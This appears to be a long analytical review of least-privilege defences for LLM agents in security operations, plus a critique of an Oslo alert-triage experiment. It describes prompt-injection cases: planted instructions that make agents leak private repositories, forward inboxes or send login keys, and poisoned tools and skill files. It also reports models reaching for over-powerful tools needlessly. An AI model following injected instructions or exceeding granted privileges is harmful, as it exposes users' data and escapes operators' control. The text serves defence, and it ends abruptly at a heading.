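General tools in an isolated environment can satisfy Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, which concerns what a program can do rather than how many tools it has. An agent with one SQL tool and access to one view may have less privilege than an agent with 20 narrow tools, if one of the 20 disables user accounts. The database also checks every statement against the login's permissions, as the principle of complete mediation requires, and the operating system does the same for files.

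A tool list can't provide this protection once the agent also has a shell. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), researchers gave coding agents a catalogue of tools, but only six of 21 runs used those tools exclusively. An operator who offers both has to rely on the limits around the shell, because the agent can ignore the list.

According to *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents*, a shell allows everything by default, while a tool catalogue exposes only the operations somebody has declared. An operator who opens a shell on an ordinary server and then removes dangerous permissions will probably miss some. It is safer to start with an empty container and add only the files the agent needs, because the agent then has no access to files the operator overlooked.

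Some supporters of general tools also recommend restricted ones for certain uses. Anthropic recommends dedicated tools for actions that are hard to reverse, because the host can check a dedicated tool's named values or show them to a person, whereas with a shell it has only a line of text to inspect. Mak and colleagues recommend a shell when the operator can isolate it, and programs restricted to approved tools when security rules require a fixed list.

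### Everything the role can read

An agent with a read-only login can still read everything that login has access to, which may be much more than the operator realises. Before giving 1,500 employees access to an agent, the security company Cyera examined a read-only database role that had seemed harmless for years. In a few cases, the role had inherited access to sensitive data through other roles. People rarely find such access by accident, but an agent that searches the database for anything relevant might.

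Operators also often don't create a separate login for the agent. Chalmers, in *Scoping AI Access to a Data Warehouse Without Exposing Raw Sensitive Data*, notes that an agent doesn't have its own permissions and acts with whatever role its connection uses. GitLab's *Snowflake CLI* (2026), a page in the company's staff handbook, describes a coding agent that by default queries the data warehouse through the employee's own connection. A shared login can be worse, because every user may gain the same access. In applications that run on Snowflake, a widely used data warehouse, queries run by default with the application's role, so every user can see whatever that role can read.

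Supporters respond by narrowing what the role can read. Snowflake recommends running queries with the permissions of the signed-in user where possible, and can also hide particular rows and columns from that user. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents* lets an administrator limit permissions only while an agent is active, so an employee's agent can have fewer permissions than the employee. SurrealDB's *Even a jailbroken LLM can't exceed its database permissions* describes a rule that limits a customer service agent to the rows belonging to the customer it is helping.

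Such rules help less in a SOC, where analysts may need to read almost every log, and an agent with an analyst's permissions could read them too. Mendral's approach is more useful here because it limits each investigation to one organisation's data. An agent investigating one client could still read all of that client's logs, though, when a template might have returned only a count of failed logins. An operator could offer a view containing only such counts, but the main reason for giving the agent SQL was to let it follow unexpected leads into the individual records, and it could not do that with counts alone.

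## The case for permissions set task by task

A list of reviewed queries and a read-only login both apply to every task. Supporters of task-by-task permissions argue that no permanent set can suit every task, because one that covers everything users might ask for is too broad for any single request, and with one that covers only the usual requests, the agent cannot complete the rest. They would have software outside the model grant only the permissions the current task needs, check each call and each movement of data against them, and withdraw them afterwards.

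Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of a coding assistant connected to the code-hosting site GitHub. A common type of access token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise one repository's open issues, it needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository. In one reported attack, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that could only read a single repository would have prevented this. But that token would not work if the user next asked the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, or to work on a different repository.

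An agent in a security operations center (SOC) needs different permissions for different tasks. It needs one employee's login records to investigate a suspicious login, and it may need to disable that employee's account to contain a confirmed attack. If it has one permanent tool list for both tasks, it can disable accounts even while it reads text that an attacker typed into a login page.

An operator could start with narrow permissions and have a person approve each extension. However, Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. Users weren't necessarily careless, since most of the requests were probably legitimate, but a prompt that people almost always approve is a weak safeguard.

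### Fixing the plan before reading the data

An ordinary agent chooses each step after reading the result of the previous one, so an instruction planted in any result can change what it does next. Under plan-then-execute, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data, and the host runs only those calls. Plan-then-execute is looser than the action-selector pattern because it returns results to the model.

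Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate permissions set task by task with an assistant that can access a user's email and calendar. The user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The model writes a plan with two calls, one that reads today's calendar and one that emails John Doe, with the body left blank. The host runs the first call, and the model fills in the body from the result. Suppose an attacker has sent a meeting invitation whose description tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The attack fails because the plan has no call that reads the inbox and already specifies the recipient.

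*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) divides the work between a planner and an executor. The planner, usually a capable model, turns the request into a structured list of steps and the tool each one requires. The executor carries out the steps and can be a smaller model or an ordinary program. A person or a second model can check the plan before anything runs.

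Another recommendation is to give the executor only the tool for its current step. If the plan is to add up some costs and then email the total, the executor has only a calculator in the first step and can send email only in the second. An attacker who plants an instruction in the cost data therefore can't make the executor send a message while it is calculating.

Plan-then-execute suits tasks whose steps a model can foresee, but many investigations have steps it can't. For an alert about a web server, a planner might decide to rank addresses by how many alerts they triggered, fetch the events for the top address and search the text files for it. If that address turns out to be the company's own vulnerability scanner, the plan doesn't include the useful next step. The plan may also be poor from the start.

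Del Rosario and colleagues suggest letting the planner revise the plan when a step fails. But if the planner reads log entries before revising, the attacker's text reaches the component that chooses the actions, which removes the main protection. An operator can reduce this risk by restricting what the planner gets back. In another pattern that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, an isolated model reads each untrusted document and returns only a yes, a no or a number, so an attacker can't pass instructions to the planner.

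The pattern also does not protect against an injection in the request itself. This matters in a SOC, where the request is often an alert that quotes text from the attacker. A cautious operator would show the planner only the fields that the detection software generates, such as the rule name and the time.

### Separating trusted from untrusted data

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, let the agent choose its steps as it works but divide it in two. The trusted agent receives the user's request, plans the work and can use every tool, but does not see text from untrusted sources. The untrusted agent reads that text and, by default, has no tools. Separate access tokens enforce this division, so it doesn't depend on how either model behaves.

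In their example, a user asks for the date and location of a conference and wants them sent by email. The trusted agent runs a web search. The software stores the results and shows the trusted agent only two labels, #DATA0 for the page's address and #DATA1 for its text. The trusted agent can't read either detail, so it asks an untrusted agent to extract them from #DATA1 and specifies that the answer must be a date and a location. The software replaces the untrusted agent's answers with two more labels, #DATA2 and #DATA3. The trusted agent then requests an email containing the labels, and the software substitutes the real values.

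If the page contained an instruction to delete the user's files, only the untrusted agent would read it, and that agent can't delete anything. But the page could also contain a false date or a phishing link, and either would pass into the email without any agent following an instruction. Kim and colleagues call this data injection.

The software therefore also checks where untrusted data is going. When a tool call contains a label, the software checks whether the untrusted agent could have used that tool. The untrusted agent couldn't have sent an email, so the software pauses and shows the user the value, its source and its destination. The labels record which values came from untrusted sources, so this check doesn't need a model's judgement. The software also pauses before a label appears in the final answer.

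Sometimes the user wants the agent to find and follow outside text, such as a program's installation instructions. The trusted agent can then request the text as instructions, and the software asks the user before releasing it. Tool developers and users can reduce these interruptions by marking a source as trusted, but an attacker who can write to that source can then reach the trusted agent.

This would suit some parts of an alert investigation better than others. An untrusted agent could extract an address from a log entry, and the trusted agent could pass the label for that address to another log search without seeing the address itself. If the operator lets the untrusted agent run that search too, no alert interrupts the work. But an analyst often chooses the next query based on the text of a log entry. The trusted agent can't see that text, so it would need a person's approval to use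 it in choosing a query.

### What Prompt Flow Integrity achieved

Kim and colleagues tested the system on two benchmarks. AgentDojo contains tasks such as handling email, banking and planning travel, with attacks planted in tool results. The second benchmark consists of operating-system tasks from AgentBench, to which they added their own attacks. They counted a task as a secure success only if the agent completed it and the attack failed.

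Across four models, an ordinary agent had a secure success rate of 27.84% on AgentDojo and only 2.63% on the operating-system tasks. Prompt Flow Integrity raised these rates to 55.67% and 67.79% respectively. Attacks on the ordinary agent succeeded in 39% to 81% of AgentDojo tasks, depending on the model, and in about 95% or more of the operating-system tasks. With Prompt Flow Integrity, no attacks succeeded for any model on either benchmark.

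The researchers got that zero by counting an attack as stopped whenever the software warned the user, because the user might refuse. Users who approve nearly every prompt would let some of these attacks through. The researchers also wrote the rules about trusted data and tool access by hand for the benchmarks, and an operator with worse rules would get worse results.

The protection also made the agent less capable. In the paper's comparison of designs, the ordinary agent completed 81.44% of AgentDojo tasks, counting those where an attack also succeeded, while Prompt Flow Integrity completed 61.86%. Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks that only the ordinary agent completed and found that in about three-quarters of them the trusted agent had mishandled untrusted data, for example by misusing a label. The models date from 2024, so current ones would probably lose less capability. The system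 also took 63% longer and cost 88% more on AgentDojo, and it took more than three times as long on the operating-system tasks.

One system that sets permissions task by task interrupted the user 1.49 times per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.11 times for an agent that asks before every tool call. At that rate, a security operations center handling 10,000 alerts a month, each as one task, would have to answer almost 15,000 prompts. An agent that mostly reads logs should trigger fewer, but the operator would still have to decide which interruptions are worth an analyst's time.

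### Restricting tools, destinations and exact values

Other systems apply the same idea at different levels of detail. According to Parkinson and colleagues, AgenTRIM restricts which tools the agent can see at each step and, like most such systems, does this outside the model.

*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) restricts the commands an agent can run, the files it can open and the network addresses it can contact. The agent's own model drafts these rules from the user's request before it calls any tool, and the user then confirms or edits them. The operator can add fixed rules, such as a ban on reading stored passwords and keys, which neither the model nor the user can override. If no rule covers a call, ClawGuard asks the user.

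In one example, a user asks an agent to summarize three blog posts and save the summary in a reports folder. The rules for this task allow the agent to fetch pages from the blog's address and write to that folder. One post contains an instruction to send the user's private login key to an outside server. The model tries to comply, but ClawGuard blocks the call because the task's rules forbid shell commands and the operator's rules forbid reading the key. The agent then writes the summary.

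Zhao and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without added defences, the models resisted at least 92.78% of attacks planted in web pages and files. They did much worse when the attack was in a tool's description or in a skill file, a set of instructions that a user installs to teach the agent a new job. ClawGuard raised the average share of attacks that failed from 62.10% to 89.50% on a benchmark of poisoned tools, and from 56.67% to 86.67% on one of poisoned skill files. In these tests, ClawGuard automatically refused every request that it would normally have sent to the user, so the results with real users could be worse.

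PAuth, described in *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), is stricter still because it checks the exact values in a call. Under the way websites usually authorise other programs, a user who wants an agent to transfer $100 to Bob has to grant it permission to make transfers, which also covers other amounts and recipients. Under PAuth, the bank receives the user's signed request, and its own model translates the request into a rule about the call the bank should expect.

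Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a credit card balance from a bank account if the balance is over $1,000. The card company reports a balance of $1,200 and signs the figure, so the agent can't alter it. The bank checks the signature, confirms that the balance is over $1,000, and calculates that the card company should receive $300. If the agent requests $301 or names another recipient, the bank asks the user before paying. In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls.

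PAuth could work well for a request like "disable this employee's account", which specifies both the action and its target. It could do much less with "find out whether anyone is attacking this server", because that request doesn't determine which addresses the agent will need to look up. PAuth can't predict a value that depends on how a model reads a document, so it has to ask the user.

### When a model writes the permissions

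ClawGuard and PAuth both use a language model to turn a request into rules, so an engineer doesn't have to write rules for every task. But a request can be ambiguous. If an analyst tells an agent to "look into this alert and deal with it", one model might allow only log searches, while another might also allow the agent to disconnect the server. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and assume the request is clear. They suggest that an agent could restate an unclear request and ask the user to confirm it.

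A model can also misread a clear request. PAuth refuses any call that its rules don't cover, so Sharma and colleagues expect most mistakes to produce an unnecessary question to the user. That seems right when the rules omit a call the task needs. But if a rule allows too much, the user isn't asked, and nobody may notice the mistake until an attacker exploits it.

Manipulation is more serious. Surapani and colleagues warn against trusting the planning model by default. The rules it writes call for the same caution, because someone who manipulates its prompt could get it to grant itself wider permissions. ClawGuard reduces this risk by drafting the rules before the agent reads any outside content. This helps less in a SOC if the alert itself contains text from the attacker. Having the analyst confirm the rules also helps, provided they read them and recognise any that are too broad.

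Iyer and Babu address the same weakness by controlling what counts as evidence of permission. Their system hides a risky tool until the task needs it and a trusted step, such as a user's confirmation, has authorised it. Text from an email or a web page can never count as authorisation. In their tests, this prevented injected instructions from triggering unauthorised risky tools. The defence failed when they let the injected text forge the authorisation.

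Having engineers set the outer limits on permissions, and letting a model choose only within them, would be sensible for a SOC. For example, engineers might rule that no investigation can delete logs or disable an administrator's account. A manipulated model could then still grant itself too many log searches, but it could not grant itself permission to do either of those things.

### Whether models choose low privilege themselves

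The results in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* suggest that it would be unwise to give an agent broad permissions and trust it to use few of them. External controls would matter less if models reliably chose the least powerful tool that could do the job. The paper's benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios, each offering three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. Two models and human reviewers checked that any of the six was sufficient.

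Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios while they still had an ordinary tool left to try. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The small models generally had higher rates.

Temporary errors, such as a lost connection, made even a model that seldom chose powerful tools overall much more likely to use one. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only five scenarios, but turned to one in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. In a SOC, an agent whose narrow query times out on a busy database could likewise switch to an administrator's tool.

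General safety training didn't stop agents from using powerful tools unnecessarily. AgentAlign, which trains agents to refuse harmful requests, cut one small Qwen model's harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at privilege worked better, but it still left Qwen3-8B using powerful tools unnecessarily in 27.02% of scenarios.

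The privilege labels that Parkinson and colleagues tested in October 2026 are a cheaper remedy. Each label gave a tool's type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. Over 27,456 runs, the researchers compared the labels with an instruction to use the least privilege necessary, with both together, with neither, and with irrelevant labels that gave response times. In the main test, every ordinary tool failed on the first call and worked on the second. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, whose rate of safe completion rose the most, were as follows:

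| What the model received | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels or instruction | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved premature use of powerful tools but hardly changed how often the model eventually used one. In one scenario, the model had to publish an article. Without the labels or the instruction, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each and then used the same powerful one. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, and this worked.

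The information in the labels mattered, because irrelevant labels didn't reduce premature use of powerful tools on any model and raised it by 12.1 percentage points on DeepSeek-v3.2. With both labels and instruction, GPT-5.2 never used a powerful tool prematurely and used one at all in only 2.4% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used powerful tools in any condition, but without help it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. When it failed, it had usually stopped after three errors and reported the failure, which is safe but leaves the work to an analyst.

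Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels complement enforcement but can't replace it. Even with the best combination, five of the eight models finished fewer than a third of the scenarios without a powerful tool. An attacker who can edit tool descriptions could also write false labels.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can request more, but only from a larger set that its owner has approved. Each extra permission is a lease that expires, and holding it visibly uses up a budget that refills over time. When the budget runs out, the agent loses everything above its baseline.

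A separate rule, the ceiling, forbids certain combinations whatever the budget. The main one is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something. The system tracks these three properties for the whole session, so an agent that has read private data can't give up that permission and then publish what it read.

The price of a permission depends on its power and on how close the session is to the forbidden combination. In their example, reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. Without the surcharge for repeated requests, the cost is:

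```
cost per minute = total power of the extra permissions × 1 / (1 − p)
```

Here p is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already includes. An agent that has read public GitHub issues has taken in untrusted input, so p is one third and the multiplier is 1.5. Permission to read a public repository's code costs 1 × 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to the repository adds a way to send information out, which raises p to two thirds and the multiplier to 3. Holding both permissions therefore costs (1 + 3) × 3, or 12 units a minute. An agent that can see these prices has a reason to read first, request write access only when it has a fix ready, and give it up afterwards. In the example this costs 93 units, compared with 240 for holding both permissions for 20 minutes.

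They also simulate an attack in which an injected instruction makes the agent collect private code. The agent obtains eight private repositories before the ninth becomes too expensive. It tries twice to publish what it has found, but the ceiling blocks both attempts. The budget only limits how many repositories the agent holds and for how long, which may not help much when copying a file takes seconds. The simulation is an illustration with invented settings, and nobody has yet shown that real agents would respond well to the prices.

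The ceiling would be awkward in a SOC. Logs contain both text from attackers and sensitive data, so an investigating agent meets two of the three conditions almost immediately. It then couldn't disconnect a machine or contact an outside service in the same session without an exception from the owner. Many operators might want that restriction, but it would prevent an agent from both investigating and containing an attack on its own.

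### When the task's own tools are enough for the attack

All of these systems work best when the attack needs something that the task doesn't. If the agent only has to read a calendar, removing its email tool stops an attacker from using the agent to send messages. But if the task is to read a web report and email a summary to the chief executive, the agent needs both tools. Del Rosario and colleagues use this case to show that an agent can follow its plan perfectly and still deliver an attacker's phishing link.

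Iyer and Babu likewise say their system cannot prevent the misuse of properly authorised tools. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) found a similar limit in an agent that writes medical reports. A more restricted workflow made other attacks less successful for every model, but attackers could manipulate the diagnosis as often as before by putting false information in the data fields, which the agent had to read to write the report.

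Checks on values and data flows can stop some of these attacks. PAuth would block a payment to the wrong person, and Prompt Flow Integrity would show the user the phishing link before the email went out. These checks help less when the attacker wants to change the agent's conclusion. For example, an agent that triages alerts needs one tool to read the logs and another to file a verdict. If an attacker plants a log entry that makes an intrusion look like routine maintenance, the attack requires only those two tools, and an operator can't remove either without ending the investigation.

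## The Oslo experiment on investigating security alerts

Eilertsen and colleagues at the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) had language models investigate an alert that contained only the words "Suspicious behaviour". The models recognised the attack in most runs when they had a short list of predefined queries, but never without it. The experiment compared restricted tools with no tools at all, so it doesn't show whether a model with open access would have done better or worse.

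The researchers limited the models to predefined queries because language models perform poorly on large volumes of unstructured logs. They had the models work the way analysts do, by getting an overview, pulling out specific evidence and then deciding whether they need more.

### From the alert to a verdict

The workflow uses one model in three roles, with different instructions for each. The investigator chooses the queries, the summariser describes the results, and the judge decides whether the alert is real. Ordinary code runs the queries and passes the results along, always in the same order.

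Before the model does anything, the code runs an overview query on the logs from Suricata, a program that inspects network traffic and raises an alert when the traffic matches a known pattern, or signature. The overview gives the number of events, how many were alerts, and the most common signatures, source addresses and destination addresses.

The investigator receives the overview with the text of the original alert and writes a plan. It can choose up to four predefined queries and may add one free-form SQL query. It must also include a grep search of the server's text logs, such as its record of logins. The paper lists these options:

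| Option | What it returns | What the model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| sids_window | The most frequent signatures, with a sample message, the highest severity and a count | A row limit |
| top_src_alerts | The addresses that caused the most alerts | A row limit |
| top_dst_alerts | The addresses that were the targets of the most alerts | A row limit |
| http_paths_alerts | The web pages involved in alerts, with a sample response code | A row limit |
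| freeform_regex | Alerts whose message matches a pattern, in order of time | The pattern and a row limit |
| free_sql | Whatever the query asks for | The whole query |
| grep | Matching lines from the text logs and a count | The keywords or pattern |

In the paper's sample plan, the model chose the queries for signatures, sources and destinations. It also searched the alert messages for strings such as "password", "upload" and "shell". The plan includes a query, timeline_alerts, that isn't on the paper's list of queries, so the list may be incomplete.

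The model also wrote a free-form query, which in simplified form was:

```
SELECT   time, addresses, signature, message, web request
FROM     suricata
WHERE    time BETWEEN ? AND ?
ORDER BY time
LIMIT    ?
```

The model's stated reason for the query was to look at some raw records. An engineer could easily have written the query in advance, leaving only the times and the row limit to be filled in.

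The code then runs the plan and passes the results, the alert and the overview to the summariser. The summariser writes a short account in plain language and lists suspicious addresses and web pages. It also matches the behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. Its instructions forbid it to invent data. In the paper's example, the summary listed 286 failed logins for a user called daryl, all from one address, and unusual web requests that suggested scanning.

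The judge receives this summary but not the logs. It can classify the alert as malicious, benign or uncertain, or request more evidence. In the example, it classified the alert as malicious with a confidence of 0.9 and recommended resetting daryl's password. When the judge requests more evidence, its output goes back to the investigator, which writes another plan. The code allows at most two rounds, which kept the experiment simple.

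The verdict in this example was correct, but the summary would have misled an analyst about the source of the failed logins. It gave the source as 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, when the attacker was on another machine. The webmail software had probably passed the attacker's guesses to a login service on the same server, which then recorded the server as the source. Blocking that address wouldn't have stopped the attack and might have broken the webmail. Eilertsen and colleagues scored only the final verdict, so a run with this mistake still counted as fully correct.

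### Limits on each query

The code restricts the queries when it runs the plan. Every SQL query covers a set period, takes its values through bound placeholders, and returns between one and five rows. If the model writes its own query, that query must be a single SELECT statement on the Suricata table, with a row limit and no words that could change data or are otherwise unsafe. The code also checks the search patterns, though the paper doesn't explain which ones the code rejects.

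The rule that allows only one kind of statement on one table is closer to a permit list, and it probably restricts the agent's queries more than the ban list of forbidden words does.

The row limit has the largest effect on what the model can find out. The sample plan contains six SQL queries, so they could return at most 30 rows, although a single address had generated thousands of events. Thirty rows are plenty when an attack is noisy enough to dominate the rankings, as a scan usually is. An attacker who made a few careful requests wouldn't appear among the top five addresses, so the model would have to find them by guessing the right pattern. The limit also makes the free-form query above of little use, because the query sorts by time and returns the first five records of the period, which come from long before the alert.

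The model can't change the time window the queries cover either. If the first sign of an intrusion came an hour before the alert, none of the queries would find it. Eilertsen and colleagues suggest letting a future version move the window.

### One attack and one invented alert

The logs come from the Austrian Institute of Technology's *AIT Log Data Set V1.1* (2020). The institute built test networks in which simulated users visited a web server for six days, and attacked each server on the fifth day. In the longer of two attacks, the attacker scanned the server, looked for valid mail accounts and guessed passwords. The attacker then used a flaw in the webmail software to upload a webshell, a file that lets an outsider run commands through a web page. The attacker also used a flaw in the mail server to gain wider control.

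Eilertsen and colleagues used half an hour of this data that included scanning, password guessing and an attempt to get into the server. For comparison, they used another half hour from the same server when no attack was under way. The Austrian Institute of Technology warns that its labels, which it didn't correct by hand, may be wrong for some log lines. Such errors matter less here than in a test of individual lines, since the researchers mainly needed to know when the attack happened.

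The alert isn't in the data. The researchers imagined a machine-learning detector that flags unusual traffic but can't identify what is unusual about it, and extracted the logs from 25 minutes before the alert to 5 minutes after it. The server, period and log files were therefore fixed before the model started. In a real SOC, working out where to look can be a large part of the job.

The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B. They chose these small models partly to keep repeated runs cheap. A hundred runs cost less than $10 for the two commercial models, and took less than an hour on one graphics card for the other two.

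They were also far behind the best models when the paper came out, and two of them are being withdrawn. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on its own platforms on 20 April 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the August 2025 version of GPT-5-mini. Researchers who want to repeat the experiment can still download Qwen and Gemma.

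### Results

For the baseline, the code sent the alert and the overview straight to the judge, skipping the investigator, the further queries and the summary. The judge received the same instructions as in the full workflow. Each model ran 100 times on each set of logs, with and without the workflow, for a total of 1,600 runs.

The verdicts below are listed as malicious / benign / uncertain. Each case had 100 runs, so the numbers are also percentages.

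| Logs | Model | Baseline verdicts | Workflow verdicts | Workflow runs with a second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Claude 3 Haiku | 0 / 1 / 99 | 94 / 0 / 6 | 15 |
| Attack | Gemma 3 27B | 0 / 100 / 0 | 81 / 4 / 15 | 37 |
| Attack | GPT-5-mini | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Attack | Qwen3 30B | 0 / 35 / 65 | 95 / 3 / 2 | 0 |
| No attack | Claude 3 Haiku | 0 / 14 / 86 | 1 / 89 / 10 | 75 |
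| No attack | Gemma 3 27B | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 52 / 48 | 35 |
| No attack | GPT-5-mini | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 98 |
| No attack | Qwen3 30B | 0 / 63 / 37 | 1 / 85 / 14 | 0 |

The share of correct verdicts rose from 0% to an average of 92.5% on the attack logs, but only from 44.25% to 56.5% on the logs without an attack.

The 0% makes the baseline look worse than it was. The baseline verdict was "uncertain" in 264 of the 400 runs and "benign" in 136, and 100 of those 136 came from Gemma, which called everything benign. These figures contradict Eilertsen and colleagues' claim that every model called the attack logs benign. The difference matters because an uncertain verdict sends the alert to an analyst, while a benign one closes it. "Uncertain" was also a sensible answer for a model that had seen only the words "Suspicious behaviour" and a few totals.

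The workflow still greatly reduced the serious mistakes. It dismissed the attack in seven of 400 runs, four with Gemma and three with Qwen, and raised a false alarm in two of the 400 runs on the other logs.

GPT-5-mini recognised the attack every time but called every case without an attack uncertain, even though it asked for a second round of evidence in 98 of those 100 runs. Claude 3 Haiku also asked for a second round in most of the runs without an attack, and at least 64 of its 89 correct verdicts in those runs must have come after a second round. The judge's instructions may explain some of GPT-5-mini's caution, since they reserve "malicious" and "benign" for cases where the model is confident. Proving that nobody is doing anything wrong is also harder than proving that somebody is guessing passwords, for which a few rows are often enough.

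The researchers defend this caution, arguing that avoiding wrong verdicts is more valuable than avoiding uncertain ones because a model that safely settles some of the alerts already saves analysts time. That is reasonable, but GPT-5-mini didn't settle any false alarms, and most alerts in a SOC are false. If 950 of 1,000 alerts were false and the rates in the table held, Claude 3 Haiku would close about 845 of the false ones. GPT-5-mini would close none, so analysts would have to look at all 1,000, although they would know which to read first.

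Gemma's accuracy on the logs without an attack fell from 100% to 52% with the workflow. However, its perfect baseline score doesn't show that it could recognize harmless logs, because it gave the same answer when there was an attack, often with no justification.

### What made the difference

The baseline model had less data than the workflow in this experiment. It saw only the overview of the Suricata logs, while the workflow could also search the text logs, where the server recorded failed logins. The 286 failures that led to the verdict in the paper's example came from those text logs, so the baseline model lacked the best evidence of password guessing. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* (2026) describes the experiment as giving the same model the same alert and the same data, with and without a structure around it, which is wrong about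 the data.

The predefined queries may have contributed less than grep did. The overview already ranks signatures, sources and destinations, and three of the four standard queries rank them again, adding little beyond the message and severity of each signature. The list of web pages and the results of the pattern search are new information. The researchers didn't remove one component at a time, for example by running the workflow with grep and no SQL, so the experiment doesn't show which ones mattered.

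The free-form query made the restriction only partial. If the models used it often and it often found something useful, the experiment would be evidence for letting a model write some of its own SQL. The researchers recorded whether each free-form query ran and whether it returned any rows, but they don't give the totals in the paper. They conclude that the models used the predefined queries well and created new ones, but they don't assess the two separately.

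The investigator's instructions helped too. They list four kinds of behaviour to look for: abuse of login details, exploitation of public web applications, webshells and scanning. All four occur in the Austrian attack. The instructions also give repeated login failures from one source as a warning sign and "failure" as a search word for grep. The four behaviours are common in attacks on web servers, so an engineer could have written the same list without looking at the data. But the models didn't have to work out what an attack on this server might look like, and the experiment didn't include any attack missing from the list, such as an employee quietly copying files with a valid password.

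Some of the improvement in the verdicts may also have come from the workflow's extra steps, which could have helped even with the same evidence. The model plans, then summarises, then judges, and it can repeat these steps.

Help Net Security attributes the improvement to constrained tools, defined steps and guardrails. The defined steps may well have contributed, but the experiment provides no evidence that the constraints did, because no model had the same logs and steps without the constraints. A comparison with open access would have needed a third version in which the model could write any query and run any shell command.

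### The same case a hundred times

The experiment ran each model a hundred times, but every run on the attack logs used the same alert and the same half hour of data. The repetitions therefore measure only how much a model's answers vary on the same input. Gemma, for instance, gave all three possible verdicts on the attack logs, so a SOC that ran it once would have had about a one in five chance of not getting the correct answer.

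The repetitions all used one attack, so they can't show how often the workflow would recognise others. This attack was also fairly easy to notice, with hundreds of failed logins and thousands of odd web requests. Even so, the sample summary reported no definite sign of exploitation or of a webshell. Judging by the description of the data, the attempt to get into the server was probably the webshell upload. If so, the workflow reached the right verdict from the conspicuous early steps and missed the more dangerous one.

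Eilertsen and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the system a proof of concept and recommend testing it on more varied attacks, real alerts and logs from different systems. The benign logs should also be more varied, because backup jobs, vulnerability scanners and employees who forget their passwords at a busy company could each produce the patterns the model is instructed to look for.

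### No test of misuse

The researchers explain the output limits as a way to avoid storing and passing on unnecessary data, which is a matter of efficiency. They don't mention least privilege. Rognsvåg (2026), in *FFI bruker KI, men anser dem som innsidetrusler*, reports that their colleagues at FFI have since recommended, for security reasons, treating language models as insider threats and giving agents as few privileges as possible.

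The experiment did not measure how much harm the guardrails prevent, because nobody attacked the workflow itself. The logs date from 2020, and the simulated attacker was trying to break into a mail server, not to manipulate a language model that would later read the logs. The paper mentions prompt injection only as a risk that future work needs to address.

In the first round, the design gives some of the protection of plan-then-execute, because the investigator writes its plan after seeing only the alert and a set of counts, signature numbers and addresses. The protection is weaker in a second round, because the summariser has by then read log entries, and its summary can reach the investigator through the judge. The judge would also have difficulty detecting a manipulated summary, because it never sees the log entries.

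## Accuracy of fixed queries against open SQL and shell access

Small models answer routine questions much more accurately with well-designed query templates than with free-form SQL. Stronger models gain less from templates, and badly designed tools can make a model less accurate than it would be with open access. Most of the evidence comes from outside security. The Oslo experiment can't show whether these findings hold for security alerts, because its baseline had no tools.

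### Three sets of tools for one database

In August 2026, Bogliolo gave four small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, 17 tasks about the film-rental database. Every model tried every task with three sets of tools. The first was a single tool that ran any SQL the model wrote, and the model's instructions included the layout of the six relevant tables. The second had five tools that ran carefully written stored queries, including film_stock. The third had four thin tools that did little more than look up rows in a table, like those a developer might write first.

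A program checked each answer against the database and gave it a score between 0 and 1, the share of checks it passed. Bogliolo ran each combination three times, and 609 of the 612 planned runs finished. The average scores were:

| Model | Free-form SQL | Well-designed templates | Thin tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 0.583 | 0.929 | 0.419 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) | 0.684 | 0.902 | 0.602 |
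| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 0.647 | 0.958 | 0.631 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.750 | 0.966 | 0.769 |
| All four | 0.666 | 0.939 | 0.605 |

The models passed every check in 85% of runs with the well-designed templates, compared with 33% for SQL and 31% for the thin tools. The smallest Llama model improved the most, from six perfect runs out of 51 with SQL to 42 with templates. Runs took an average of 4.4 seconds with templates and 17.3 seconds with SQL.

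### Why the thin tools did badly

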